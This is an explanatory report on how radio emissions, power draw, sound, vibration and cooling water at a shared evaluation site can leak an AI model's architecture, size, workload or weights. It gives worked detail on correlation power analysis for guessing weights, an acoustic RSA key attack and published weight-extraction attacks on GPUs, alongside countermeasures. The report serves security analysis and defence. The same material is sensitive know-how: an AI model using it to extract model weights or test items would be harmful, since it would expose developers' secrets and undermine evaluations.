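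The recovered architecture can also help an attacker cause errors in the original model. The attacker trains a stand-in, looks for inputs that make it produce errors, and tries them on the original. Xiao and colleagues did this with five image classifiers. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time on average when the stand-in used the recovered architecture, compared with 31% when it was a mixture of common architectures. They did not test language models, so it is unclear whether knowing the layer sizes would make a chatbot easier to manipulate.

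The most sensitive part of a language model's plan may be the model's size, which many developers keep secret. In a standard transformer with L layers of width d, the layers contain roughly 12Ld² weights. An eavesdropper who can make out 80 layers of width 8,192 can estimate that the model has about 64 billion weights. The estimate fails for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The plan also gives an attacker a starting point for stealing the weights.

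An architecture also takes very little information to describe. A transformer repeats nearly the same block throughout, so about a dozen numbers specify it, perhaps 200 bits in all. At the 5 kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate, those bits would leak in 0.04 seconds. The architecture stays the same for every token, so averaging the signal over many tokens works well. A leakage cap that protects the weights for years therefore does not protect the architecture. A model owner who wants to keep the architecture secret needs a signal too weak or too muddled to read even after hours of averaging.

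### From one gaming card to a rack

None of these radio experiments used a data-centre accelerator, let alone a rack of them. Several differences between the hardware tested and such a rack should make eavesdropping harder, but at least one could make it easier.

Accelerators such as the H200 differ from gaming cards partly in their memory. They use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit millimetres from the processor in the same package. The wires are much shorter than on a gaming card, and each runs more slowly, so the memory clock ought to radiate less. But there are thousands of these wires, and none of the studies measured how much they radiate. The voltage regulators might be a better target. An H200 can draw 700 watts through them, considerably more than any card ModelSpy was tested on, and Callan and colleagues found that regulator emissions reflect the power drawn.

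A metal chassis weakens the signal but does not block it. Zhan and colleagues compared a computer case with a translucent side panel to one made entirely of metal. The metal case cut the range in some directions, but in many others they could still pick up every card from 3 metres or more. Server chassis have fewer large openings than desktop cases, and rack doors add another layer of metal. But server chassis also have rows of air vents and dozens of cables, and a cable can carry a signal out through a gap that would otherwise be too small for it. The parties would have to measure how much of the signal escapes from a closed rack.

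Splitting a model across many accelerators with tensor parallelism could help an eavesdropper. Every chip computes a slice of the same layer and waits for the others before starting the next, so their signals get stronger and weaker together. Eight chips would give off about eight times the power of one, a gain of 9 dB, which in open space carries a signal nearly three times as far.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers. While one chip works on the first layers for one batch of questions, another works on the last layers for an earlier batch, so an antenna across the room picks up a mixture of their signals. The signals also mix when each chip runs its own copy of a small model. If eight chips do unrelated work and emit equally strong signals, each signal is about 8 dB weaker than the other seven combined. Maia and colleagues saw a similar effect on a single card, where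 an unrelated job using 45 to 50% of the card's capacity was enough to mask the network.

Mixed signals from several chips may still be separable. Zhan and colleagues found that the clocks of two similar cards can differ slightly in frequency, which let them derive a separate trace for each card. This may not work for dozens of chips, or for chips that share a clock source. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to isolate the chips but leave this for future work. A sensor on each power cable would separate the signals, since neighbouring cards did not disrupt Maia and colleagues' measurements when the cables were more than 7 mm apart. But guards should spot such a sensor, and many data-centre accelerators plug into a shared board instead of having their own cables.

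Transformers seem no harder to read than image networks. For variants of BERT, an early language model, ModelSpy's sequences needed edits to only 9% of the layers, fewer than for the deep image networks. Transformers' repeated blocks probably help, because an eavesdropper can correct a misread block by comparing it with its neighbours. Xiao and colleagues also show recordings of a GPU running Llama, a more recent language model, and say that its main components are detectable, but they give no accuracy for it.

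Speed is a bigger obstacle than the type of network. ModelSpy reduces its recordings to 10,000 points a second, which suited test runs that lasted about an eighth of a second. A language model that produces 100 tokens a second goes through all its layers in 10 milliseconds. If it has 80 layers, each gets about one point on the recording, which is too few to show how the signal changes within a layer. A finer recording would let in more noise, though averaging over thousands of tokens could remove much of it. Prefill should be easier to read, since a long prompt keeps the chip on each layer for longer.

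The eavesdropper also needs practice recordings from a similar setup. ModelSpy's accuracy in labelling layers fell to about 70% when Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of cards and tested it on another. It fell to 67% when they trained it on networks running in PyTorch and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, another software library. A test owner can buy the right accelerator but probably can't get the private software that a leading developer uses to run its models. This gives the model owner some protection, at least until the software leaks or the test owner learns to read the signal without it.

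## What the building's power supply reveals

The current in the cables that supply the hardware rises and falls with the work the chips do. The host owns those cables and can measure the current from its own plant room, whereas an antenna has to be within several metres of the hardware. A chain of equipment between the chips and the plant room smooths out most of the faster changes in current, so what the host can learn depends largely on which changes get through.

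### From the chip to the meter

Electricity arrives at a large data centre at about 13,800 volts and reaches the processor at about 1 volt. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, describe the usual steps in between. Here they are in reverse, from the chip outwards, with rough figures for what each one smooths:

| Stage | What it does | Changes it smooths |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulator beside the chip | Lowers the voltage to about 1 V | Those lasting less than about 50 microseconds |
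| Power supply in the server or rack | Turns alternating current into direct current | Many of those lasting up to about 50 milliseconds |
| Distribution unit | Divides a feed among racks | Almost none, but the racks' currents add together here |
| Backup supply (UPS) | Runs the site from batteries if the grid fails | Few of those lasting seconds |
| Transformer and building meter | Lower the grid voltage and record the total | Those shorter than the meter's averaging time |

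Energy storage sets the limits. A converter can deliver more energy than it takes in only by drawing on a reserve. A one-millifarad capacitor charged to 400 volts, roughly the reserve in a large server power supply, holds 80 joules. If the server draws another 1,000 watts, that reserve lasts 80 milliseconds at most, and after that the extra current has to come from upstream. Jensen and colleagues consider capacitors and coils practical only for changes of up to about 50 milliseconds, and longer changes require batteries.

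The voltage regulator reacts in less than a microsecond, according to *From Grid to Chip*, a review by Song, Kong and colleagues (2026). The regulator and the capacitors around it remove nearly all the detail that someone stealing model weights would need. Gargiulo and Kulp found that at most about 1.5% of the varying signal on an H200 accelerator's power cable was above 20 kHz. One cycle at 20 kHz lasts 50 microseconds, long enough for an H200 at full speed to do about 20 billion multiplications. So even at the card's own cable, an eavesdropper records the combined effect of billions of multiplications.

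The server's power supply filters out much of the remaining fluctuation. It has to draw current in step with the mains voltage, and the circuit that ensures this usually takes several mains cycles to adjust to a new load. As a rule of thumb, fluctuations much faster than 20 Hz are weaker on the mains side. Some newer data centres distribute direct current at 800 volts instead. Song and colleagues point out that this connects the racks more directly to one another, so faster changes may travel further.

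Conventional backup supplies have large batteries, but Jensen and colleagues say they are not designed to smooth power swings lasting seconds. Some equipment makes certain rhythms stronger. Song and colleagues list several cases, including one in Texas in 2024 in which server power supplies with old firmware set off a 23 Hz oscillation of up to 50 megawatts. In the Midwest in 2023, data-centre power electronics that accidentally cycled once a second repeatedly set off an 11 Hz oscillation in the grid. These oscillations come from the power equipment and have little to do with any model, but a workload whose rhythm matched one of them could be easier to detect at the substation than at the rack.

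### What one accelerator's cable shows

The best measurements come from the inner end of this chain. For their H200 recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable and detects changes in its current without touching the metal. They took 10 million readings a second and made 930 traces of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from 17 open language models of 4 to 21 billion weights, recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 workloads such as sorting, copying memory and idling.

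They reduced each trace to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal divides among frequency bands. None of the numbers depends on the signal's overall strength. One classifier then separated AI work from other work, and a second separated training from inference. Together, the classifiers achieved the 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

Training stands out from inference because inference has only the forward pass, in which the model processes some text. A training step also works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then changes the weights (the optimizer update). During the update, the arithmetic units are probably idle most of the time, waiting for data from memory, so the current dips.

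An eavesdropper would not need fast equipment. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still about 95%. The phases of training differed most below 200 Hz.

The experiment has two gaps that matter for a shared site. Its "inference" workload was prefill only. The card repeatedly processed batches of 512-token texts without generating any output, whereas a real evaluation may spend most of its time on decode. The probe also recorded nothing below 34 Hz, and a server's power supply weakens much of the signal above 20 Hz, so the fine pattern the classifier learned may never reach the mains. Slower features, such as a dip that repeats once per training step, are much more likely to reach it.

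### Training as a once-a-second cycle

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied that slower signal in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they repeatedly compute together and then pause together to exchange results, and power drops during each pause. The paper borrows its model of this cycle from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In that model, each cycle takes about a second and power drops by about 30%.

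The cycle varies in length because an overheating chip or a busy network can slow a step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore cut each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculated how strongly the power varied at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Their software then searched for a strong frequency that changed only slightly from one piece to the next. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of training runs, even when the cycle's frequency drifted widely. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose frequency drifted by 0.4 Hz.

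A cheap meter would be enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. If the averaging lasts a full second, each reading covers a whole cycle, including both the high and low parts, and the detection rate falls to 32%.

All of these results come from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real facility, since operators treat such data as confidential. Ko and Zhu based the training half of the model on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also assumed that everything between the accelerators and the meter passes the power through unchanged. They call claims about what reaches an outside sensor "predictions" until somebody measures both ends of that path at the same time.

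The assumption is fairly safe for a one-second cycle, as long as the site has no batteries that smooth the load. Capacitors can't bridge half a second at these power levels, and the one-second cycling in the Midwest did reach the grid. Vanfretti (2026) analysed power swings measured at a data centre's substation in Dominion Energy's grid. The swings resembled those of a cycling load, although they looked at first like instability after a line failure. Neither case shows that anyone could have told from outside what the computers were doing.

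The result may also not apply to a small site, because the deep drop in power comes from many accelerators pausing together. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100 accelerator, which has no others to wait for, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4%. A rack of 8 or 72 accelerators would be somewhere in between, and its cycle frequency could be above the band they searched.

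### Recognising the model

The evidence on model size comes from sensors inside the accelerator, not from measurements at the mains. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues read an Nvidia A40's power and temperature sensors about seven times a second, using a standard program that any user can run. They were studying the risk that cloud customers who share an accelerator might spy on one another.

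The researchers recorded eight public language models from four families for two minutes at a time. A classifier identified the correct family 89% of the time on average. Within Google's T5 family, it then always identified the correct number of attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer that relate tokens to one another. For nine models the researchers built, it got the number of heads right every time and the number of layers right at least 96% of the time. Much of this accuracy is explained by larger models drawing more power and warming the chip faster. Running another job on the same card made little difference to how accurately the classifier identified the family.

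These scores overstate what a host could do. The classifier was trained on 80 of the 100 traces of each model and tested on the other 20, so it only had to recognise models from its training set. A leading developer's private model would not be in any such training set. The public language models tested were also small, with at most about 3 billion weights. Nvidia told the researchers that operators should turn such readings off for sensitive uses, and a shared site could do that.

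Turning off the sensors doesn't change the current, and changes slow enough to be captured at seven readings a second also pass through the power supply. A host with a meter on a single server's feed could probably record something similar to the *Energon* power traces, mixed with the power drawn by the processors and fans. Nobody has published an attempt to do this.

A host could also try to estimate the size of an unknown model from its energy use. A model that uses all its weights for every token does about two operations per weight per token, so someone who knew the number of tokens and the energy per operation could estimate the number of weights. The test owner knows how long its questions are and may see the answers. But the energy per operation is hard to determine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that it depends on the number format,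 the supply voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore draw the same power as many efficient ones.

The study examined how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a power meter. On A100s, in the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. An honest model owner wouldn't be disguising the workload, so a host could estimate the model's size more closely than this figure suggests. The estimate might still be rough, enough to tell a 7-billion-weight model from a 700-billion one but perhaps not from a 15-billion one.

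### What a host could learn during a test

The host can easily tell when the test starts and ends, because an idle rack draws far less power than a busy one and almost any meter will show the difference. The host would also notice a crash, a restart or a section that the parties ran twice. The load also shows roughly how many accelerators are running. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite a peak of 8.4 kilowatts for one type of H100 server, so a steady 34 kilowatts, after subtracting the cooling, would suggest about four such servers.

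The timing of the test is harder to interpret. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes accelerators as drawing high power in prefill, less in decode and very little when idle. Suppose the parties run one test item at a time on a model that writes 100 tokens a second. A 1,000-token answer then takes ten seconds, and a meter with half-second readings could measure its length to within about 50 tokens. A test owner that hosts the evaluation would know when each question was asked and could learn how long the model spent on it. That may be more than the model owner agreed to reveal if only a final score was supposed to leave the room.

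A model owner that hosts the hardware would care more about prefill. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that long prompts raise prefill's share of the energy used. A part of the test with long documents might therefore look different in the power readings from a part with one-line questions, although a short prompt takes so little time to process that a slow meter may miss it.

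Most evaluations run items in batches because this is much faster than running them one at a time. Inference software normally processes dozens of items together and starts a new one whenever another finishes. The items' separate power fluctuations then combine into one fairly steady load, from which a host could recover averages and totals but probably not the length of a particular answer. What the host can learn may therefore depend more on how the parties schedule the test than on the quality of the host's meter.

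Nobody has shown that a building's power meter can reveal text or weights, or published an experiment that recovers a model's size or architecture from a building's supply. Researchers have inferred private facts from GPU power, but they used readings taken at the GPU.

The Shannon–Hartley formula gives a further reason to doubt that weights could leak through the building's power supply. A meter that takes two readings a second can capture a bandwidth of 1 Hz. Even if the signal were a million times as powerful as the noise, the meter could deliver only about 20 bits per second, and 70 billion 8-bit weights would take nearly 900 years. A better probe at the host's switchgear might get 20 Hz of useful bandwidth, or 400 bits per second at the same signal-to-noise ratio. The weights would still take 44 years, but a thousand test items would take under four hours.

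Only malicious software could come near these rates. The calculation assumes that only slow changes in the load reach the mains, but power supplies also put some high-frequency noise there. If that noise follows the load, as the radio emission of voltage regulators does, it could carry more detail than the slow changes. The parties would have to test their own equipment to find out.

### The same meter as a safeguard

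Both parties may want someone to monitor the power supply for signs of training. A model owner could cheat by training the model on the test items before it answers them, and an agreement that limits training would achieve little if a party could train models unnoticed at a jointly guarded site.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that looks for hidden training using nine readings, taken once a second, that every recent Nvidia accelerator provides without slowing down. These readings pass through software that the operator controls, so an operator could replay old ones. A meter on the cable avoids this problem because its readings don't pass through that software.

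However, an honest evaluation could look like training on the power meter. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference doesn't produce the repeated facility-wide swings that training does. That is true of a service with many users who send requests at random, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation may be different because the machines repeat the same steps together. In one of their simulations, requests came in a regular pattern about once a second, and every classifier they tried labelled at least 97% of those recordings as training. The parties could deal with this by recording a rehearsal with dummy questions to see beforehand what the test looks like on the meter.

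The meter is also better at detecting training than at limiting how much takes place. Kimpson and colleagues could reduce undetectable computation from 116% of the machine's capacity to about 6%, but only under the tightest restrictions, which included letting an inspector rerun the declared work under known conditions. Operators of ordinary data centres would resist that. A shared site brings the model, the test items and both parties together, so rerunning a sample of the test there is at least conceivable.

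Batteries or filters that flatten the load would make it hard for the host to read the test's pattern of power use from the plant room, but they would hide a training run just as well. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the accelerators' side of any such storage. At a shared site, that means putting it inside the guarded room. The recording would then be as sensitive as the signal the batteries were meant to hide, and the parties would have to agree on who keeps it. They could have a small computer in the room analyse the recording, report only whether it found signs of training, and then erase the recording.

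They should also use the slowest meter that works, because two readings a second reveal far less than ten million. But the slow method depends on the once-a-second cycle of a large cluster, and a single rack may not produce a clear cycle. The method that works on a single accelerator needs thousands of readings a second from a probe on its power cable, which is close to what an eavesdropper would want. A model owner might reasonably refuse to allow such a probe in the room, and the test owner would then have to rely on software readings and on guards who know how long the test should take.

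## Sound, vibration and cooling water

A rack turns nearly all its electricity into heat and a very small part into sound. Filters and batteries on the power cable do not block either, and the heat has to leave the room or the machines will shut down.

### What makes the noise

The faintest of these sounds, the high-pitched noise of vibrating coils and capacitors that PC owners call coil whine, carries the most detail. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013), in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, traced it on an old desktop PC by spraying the capacitors of the processor's voltage regulator with freezing liquid, one at a time. The sound changed sharply when they chilled one capacitor that was bulging with age. Older machines generally gave off more useful sound. An evaluation rack would be newer than the machines they tested, but its regulators carry far more current,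 so it is hard to say which would be noisier.

Fans and pumps are much louder, but they usually respond to temperature, which lags behind the workload. The frequency of a fan's main tone is its revolutions per second times its number of blades, so a five-blade fan at 12,000 revolutions per minute hums at 1,000 Hz. All these parts also shake the rack, and its feet and pipes carry the vibration into the floor and out of the room.

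### How a laptop's sound gave away its key

Genkin, Shamir and Tromer used coil whine to recover keys for RSA, a common encryption method whose private key comes from two large secret prime numbers. An ordinary microphone picks up sound to about 20 kHz and an ultrasonic one to a few hundred kilohertz, but a processor takes billions of steps a second. Neither microphone can pick out a single step, so the researchers made each secret bit affect a great many steps.

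They sent the laptop encrypted messages they had designed and worked out one of the primes, q, one bit at a time, starting with the most significant. Each message was a number made up of the bits of q they already knew, followed by a 0 and then all 1s. If the next bit of q was 1, this number was smaller than q, and the decryption software used it unchanged. If the bit was 0, the number was larger than q, and the software first subtracted q, which left random-looking digits.

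The software then multiplied by the resulting number 2,048 times. When the number still had its long run of 1s, a shortcut in the multiplication turned much of it into zeros, which the program skipped. A single secret bit therefore changed the laptop's workload for hundreds of milliseconds, long enough to alter the pitch of its whine. Once the researchers had half the bits of q, they could calculate the rest with known mathematics.

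Recovering a 4,096-bit key took about an hour. For some laptops, a mobile phone 30 cm away was enough. A sensitive microphone worked from about 1 metre, or from 4 metres with a $40 plastic dish behind it. According to PC Perspective's *a potentially more harmful coil whine issue* (2016), a later demonstration reached 33 feet (about 10 metres).

### Whether a model's run has a similar weakness

A test owner chooses the model's inputs, much as Genkin and colleagues chose their messages. The model also reuses its weights, so many values inside a run depend on the same weight. Horvath and colleagues exploit this in their electromagnetic attack.

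In an ordinary run, no single secret bit can change the whole workload. A chip does the same number of multiplications whatever the weights are, and their values only slightly affect the energy it uses. Each cycle of a 20 kHz sound combines the effects of billions of multiplications, so any one weight has almost no effect on what a microphone picks up. In the RSA attack, by contrast, the number the attacker chose went into thousands of multiplications in a row.

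Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because the input determines which blocks of weights the chip uses. But that choice can change with every token and in every layer, so it lasts for a fraction of a millisecond rather than hundreds of milliseconds.

The RSA attack also had to be adaptive, because each message depended on the bits already recovered. The parties can prevent such adaptation by fixing the full list of test items before the run starts. This takes almost no effort and would also hamper similar attacks by radio or through the power cable.

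The timing of a run may be easier to hear than its contents. At 100 tokens a second, a model with 80 layers runs through all of them 100 times a second and starts a new layer 8,000 times a second. Both rates are within the range of a phone's microphone, and dividing the higher by the lower gives the number of layers. Batching wouldn't hide this, because the whole batch moves through the layers together. This is an inference from the timing, and nobody has shown that the two tones are audible next to a working rack.

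The closest experiment is by Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Music to My Ears*. They put a small microphone 10 cm from a desktop computer with an Nvidia gaming card, took off the side panel and fixed the card's fan at 60% of full speed. Software trained on the recordings could identify with 85.5% accuracy which of ten well-known image-recognition networks was running, compared with 10% for guessing. That was the best result from several combinations of classifier and image set, and the others scored between 59.5% and 75.5%. At 120 cm, the accuracy of the best combination fell to 49%.

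The method did much worse on networks that were not in its training data. When the card ran a variant of a familiar network, the software identified the right family at most 42% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A leading developer's private model would probably be even harder to identify. Arefin and Serwadda did not try to recover weights, and their networks processed images, not text.

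No published experiment has recovered a model's weights or a language model's text from the sound of a GPU. In *SoK: Acoustic Side Channels*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly fifty papers from 2000 to 2024 on information leaking through sound. The targets included keyboards, printers, door keys and DNA synthesisers, but none of the papers recovered anything from a neural network. As late as October 2026, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* described earlier attacks on working language models as using shared caches and network traffic.

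A monitor in the room could be a bigger risk to the test items than the rack. *Synesthesia* (Genkin, Pattani and colleagues, 2018) shows that on-screen text can be detected from the faint noise of a screen's electronics. A parabolic microphone can record this noise from 10 metres away, and a phone on the desk or a webcam's microphone can also pick it up. The parties should keep test items off every screen in the room.

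### Fan noise in shared data centres

Fan noise carries less detail than coil whine, but it is easier to record from the next rack. In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied data centres where several companies run their own servers on a shared power supply. They considered a malicious tenant who wants to overload that supply and has to guess when the neighbours are drawing the most power.

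In a quiet laboratory, the energy of the servers' noise rose roughly with the 6.8th power of their electricity use, so 10% more power nearly doubled the noise. In a real data centre, the air conditioning drowned out the servers until the researchers filtered out sound below 200 Hz. Raising a rack's power from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts still increased the noise only 1.7-fold, compared with the roughly elevenfold increase expected from the laboratory results.

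They then placed four microphones near one real rack and two loudspeakers playing recorded server noise, and wrote software to separate the sources. In a year-long simulation built from these recordings, the attacker caught 54% of the chances to cause an overload, and 48% of its attempts succeeded. Such chances existed only about 7% of the time, so attempts at random times would have succeeded far less often. The method worked over a few metres. The fans took about a minute to respond to the largest jump in load.

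A host with a power meter would learn little from fan noise, because the meter gives the same information sooner and more precisely. The noise matters more if the parties install batteries to flatten the electrical load, because the chips still produce heat in step with their work and the fans respond to it. Running the fans at full speed throughout would stop their noise from varying with the chips' work. Islam and colleagues consider this far too wasteful for a commercial data centre, but it would be acceptable for a test that lasts a day.

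### Through the air, the floor and the pipes

Airborne sound is a poor channel for an eavesdropper who has only the rack's own noise to work with, because its bandwidth is narrow and fans close to the coils mask their sound. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer had to pause their attack whenever a laptop's fan came on, but the fans in an air-cooled rack run throughout the test. Liquid cooling removes many of those fans and much of the masking noise.

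Solids and water carry vibration further than air does and with less loss, which a deliberate transmitter can exploit. In MIRI's survey, purpose-built devices sent 100 to 800 kilobits per second through up to 6 metres of air, and 19 kilobits to 17 megabits per second through several centimetres of metal or liquid. Few experiments have tested transmission along the length of a cooling pipe, but MIRI expects the capacity to be high. Water also conducts electricity, and MIRI estimates that a voltage signal could carry hundreds of kilobits per second through it.

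Nothing in an ordinary server can transmit sound at those rates, so they matter only if somebody hid a transmitter in the rack. MIRI points out that ultrasonic transmitters have no legitimate place in such hardware.

A hidden sensor in the floor is harder to rule out. Optical fibre can sense vibration along its whole length, over kilometres, and commercial equipment can read vibrations up to 50 kHz, which would cover the 35 kHz whine of the laptop in the hour-long RSA attack. A host has good reasons to lay fibre in a data-centre floor, and the guards would have trouble telling an ordinary network cable from one used as a sensor.

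### Breaking the path

To reduce vibration through solids, MIRI proposes leaving air between racks and putting vibration mounts underneath them. A mount works well only above its natural frequency. An ideal mount with a natural frequency of 10 Hz reduces a 100 Hz vibration about a hundredfold, or 40 dB, but does not reduce a slow sway. Vibration would also bypass the mount if the rack touched a wall or a rigid pipe.

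Sound can still travel through the water inside flexible hoses. A heat exchanger is only a partial solution because it separates the two bodies of water with thin metal, and ultrasound can pass through both. MIRI proposes letting the water fall through open air into a tank inside the enclosure. Very little sound crosses from water to air and back, and a transparent tank would let inspectors see that nobody has run a cable through the pipe. However, the water loses its pressure when it falls, so the loop needs another pump.

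Metal panels reflect most airborne ultrasound, but the machines need openings for cooling air. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer warn that the honeycomb vents on shielded equipment block radio waves but let sound through. MIRI suggests ducts with right-angled bends, each of which should weaken ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB. Bends are less effective against low-frequency fan noise, whose wavelengths can exceed a metre.

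Masking noise is hard to get right. Most ordinary background noise is below 10 kHz, so an eavesdropper can filter it out and keep the higher-pitched coil whine. Running another program to mask the first can help the attacker. When Genkin, Shamir and Tromer tried this, the useful signal moved from 35–38 kHz down to 32–35 kHz, and more sensitive microphones are available for lower frequencies. A useful noise generator would have to cover the ultrasonic range with noise that the host can't predict and subtract. Both parties would also have to inspect the generator, because its loudspeaker can transmit hidden messages.

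MIRI would interrupt the masking noise at unpredictable moments to listen for transmitters. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, so a transmitter would have little chance to stop in time. These interruptions would not reveal a hidden microphone.

### Coolant as a slow power meter

The water leaving a rack carries away heat at a rate of

P = ṁ c ΔT

where ṁ is the mass of water flowing per second, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4,200 joules), and ΔT is the rise in temperature. One litre a second that returns 10 °C warmer carries 42 kilowatts. A host that can measure the temperature rise to within 0.1 °C can therefore estimate the load to within about 0.4 kilowatts, if it also knows the flow exactly.

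Holding the flow or the temperature of the cooling water steady doesn't hide the load. If the pumps run at constant speed, the water temperature changes with the load. When a controller keeps the temperature constant, the flow and the pump noise change instead.

Water temperature responds slowly, which limits what it reveals. If the loop holds 100 litres, a one-second drop of 10 kilowatts cools the water by only about 0.02 °C. The once-a-second cycle of a large training run would disappear, but the start and end of the test and any long change in workload would remain visible. Air also carries heat slowly. Islam, Ren and Wierman showed in *A First Look at Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* that recirculating hot air carries information about neighbours' power use, but the heat can take around 100 seconds to reach the next tenant's sensors.

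If temperature changes are detectable only up to 0.01 Hz (one cycle every 100 seconds) and the signal is 40 dB above the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a ceiling of about 0.13 bits per second. Even malicious software that deliberately varied the load would need more than a year to send a thousand test items this way, but it could send a 200-bit description of the architecture in 25 minutes.

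The parties can hide most of the remaining detail by putting the pumps, heat exchangers, chillers and a large water tank inside the guarded zone. At 42 kilowatts, ten cubic metres of water take nearly three hours to warm by 10 °C, so the tank would smooth out changes that last a few minutes. The heat still has to leave the site eventually, and a host that measures it at the outer wall could work out roughly how much electricity the test used.

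## Whether leakage could reveal model weights

A host can roughly estimate how much work a rack did from the warmth of the cooling water, but recovering the weights takes far finer detail. Each weight is one number among billions, and it affects the signal only when the chip uses it. Attackers search for weights with correlation analysis, a guess-and-check method related to the one used on smart cards. Researchers have recovered weights from small chips this way, with a probe held close to the circuit. Nobody has published an attack that recovered a whole language model, or even one weight from a data-centre accelerator.

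### Guessing one weight

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The chip keeps each running sum in a register, a small store for one binary number. When it writes a new sum over the old one, some bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) predict a chip's power use by counting these flips.

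Suppose a register holds 3 and the chip is about to add an input multiplied by a secret weight. The attacker knows the input and wants to learn whether the weight is 5 or 4. If the input is 1 and the weight is 5, the register changes from 3 (000011) to 8 (001000), and three bits flip. If the weight is 4, the register changes to 7 (000111), and only one bit flips. The table repeats this for six inputs and adds invented readings with a little noise.

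| Known input | New sum if weight is 5 | Bits flipped | New sum if weight is 4 | Bits flipped | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 11 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 15 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 23 | 2 | 19 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 28 | 5 | 23 | 2 | 30 |
| 6 | 33 | 2 | 27 | 2 | 24 |

The readings rise and fall with the predictions for 5 but not with those for 4. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely they match:

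r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Here p is the predicted number of flips, m is the reading, and a bar marks an average. The coefficient is 1 when predictions and readings match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The right guess scores 0.95 and the wrong one 0.08. Among the other whole numbers from 1 to 7, 1 scores highest, at 0.71. That is high for a wrong guess, but chance has a large effect with only six readings.

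On a real chip, even the right guess may have a correlation of only 0.01, because the rest of the chip is switching too. With N traces, a wrong guess typically has a correlation of about 1/√N by chance. That is 0.01 for 10,000 traces, so the attacker could not tell the right guess from the wrong ones. With 300,000 traces it is about 0.002, and a correlation of 0.01 stands out even among thousands of candidates. If the right guess's correlation is halved, the attacker needs four times as many traces.

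The register in the example starts at 3 because an attacker could not tell a weight of 5 from a weight of 10 if it started at 0. Doubling a binary number only shifts its bits along. Horváth and colleagues note that several candidates can produce the same predictions, and that modelling the change from one running sum to the next can help tell them apart.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

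*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* traces this line of research to CSI NN, a 2019 attack on networks running on microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household devices. CSI NN identified the layers by inspecting leakage traces and recovered the weights by correlation analysis. The chips ran at 20 to 84 MHz and processed the network one step at a time, so each multiplication left its own mark on the trace. According to Horváth and colleagues, the attack recovered about 7 bits of each 32-bit weight.

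Newer work on such chips is much more exact. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight from a microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. They first recorded 50,000 traces using known random weights to learn how the power signal varies with the number of 1 bits in a product. They then loaded a fixed weight of 1.43, and their software searched for it by making coarse guesses and refining the best ones in three stages. The software found the exact value 99% of the time with 171 traces, and every time with 263 or more.

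The conditions favoured the attacker. Fillo and colleagues practised on the same board they attacked, chose the input and targeted the first multiplication of the run.

Graphics processors are harder to attack because they do many multiplications at once, and not always at the same moment in each run. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two small Nvidia boards made for devices such as cameras and drones. On the older one, the Jetson Nano, they recorded for 10 days, and the hardest weights needed up to 20 million traces. Lining up the traces took another day or two, and each weight then took about six minutes of computing. They report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which used 8-bit weights, recording took one day and an average of 300,000 traces was enough.

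*BarraCUDA* attacked the processors' general-purpose cores. Large models mostly run on matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, and these do many more multiplications per instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the matrix units of a Jetson Orin Nano. They photographed the bare chip in infrared to find the right circuits, placed a probe over them and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network.

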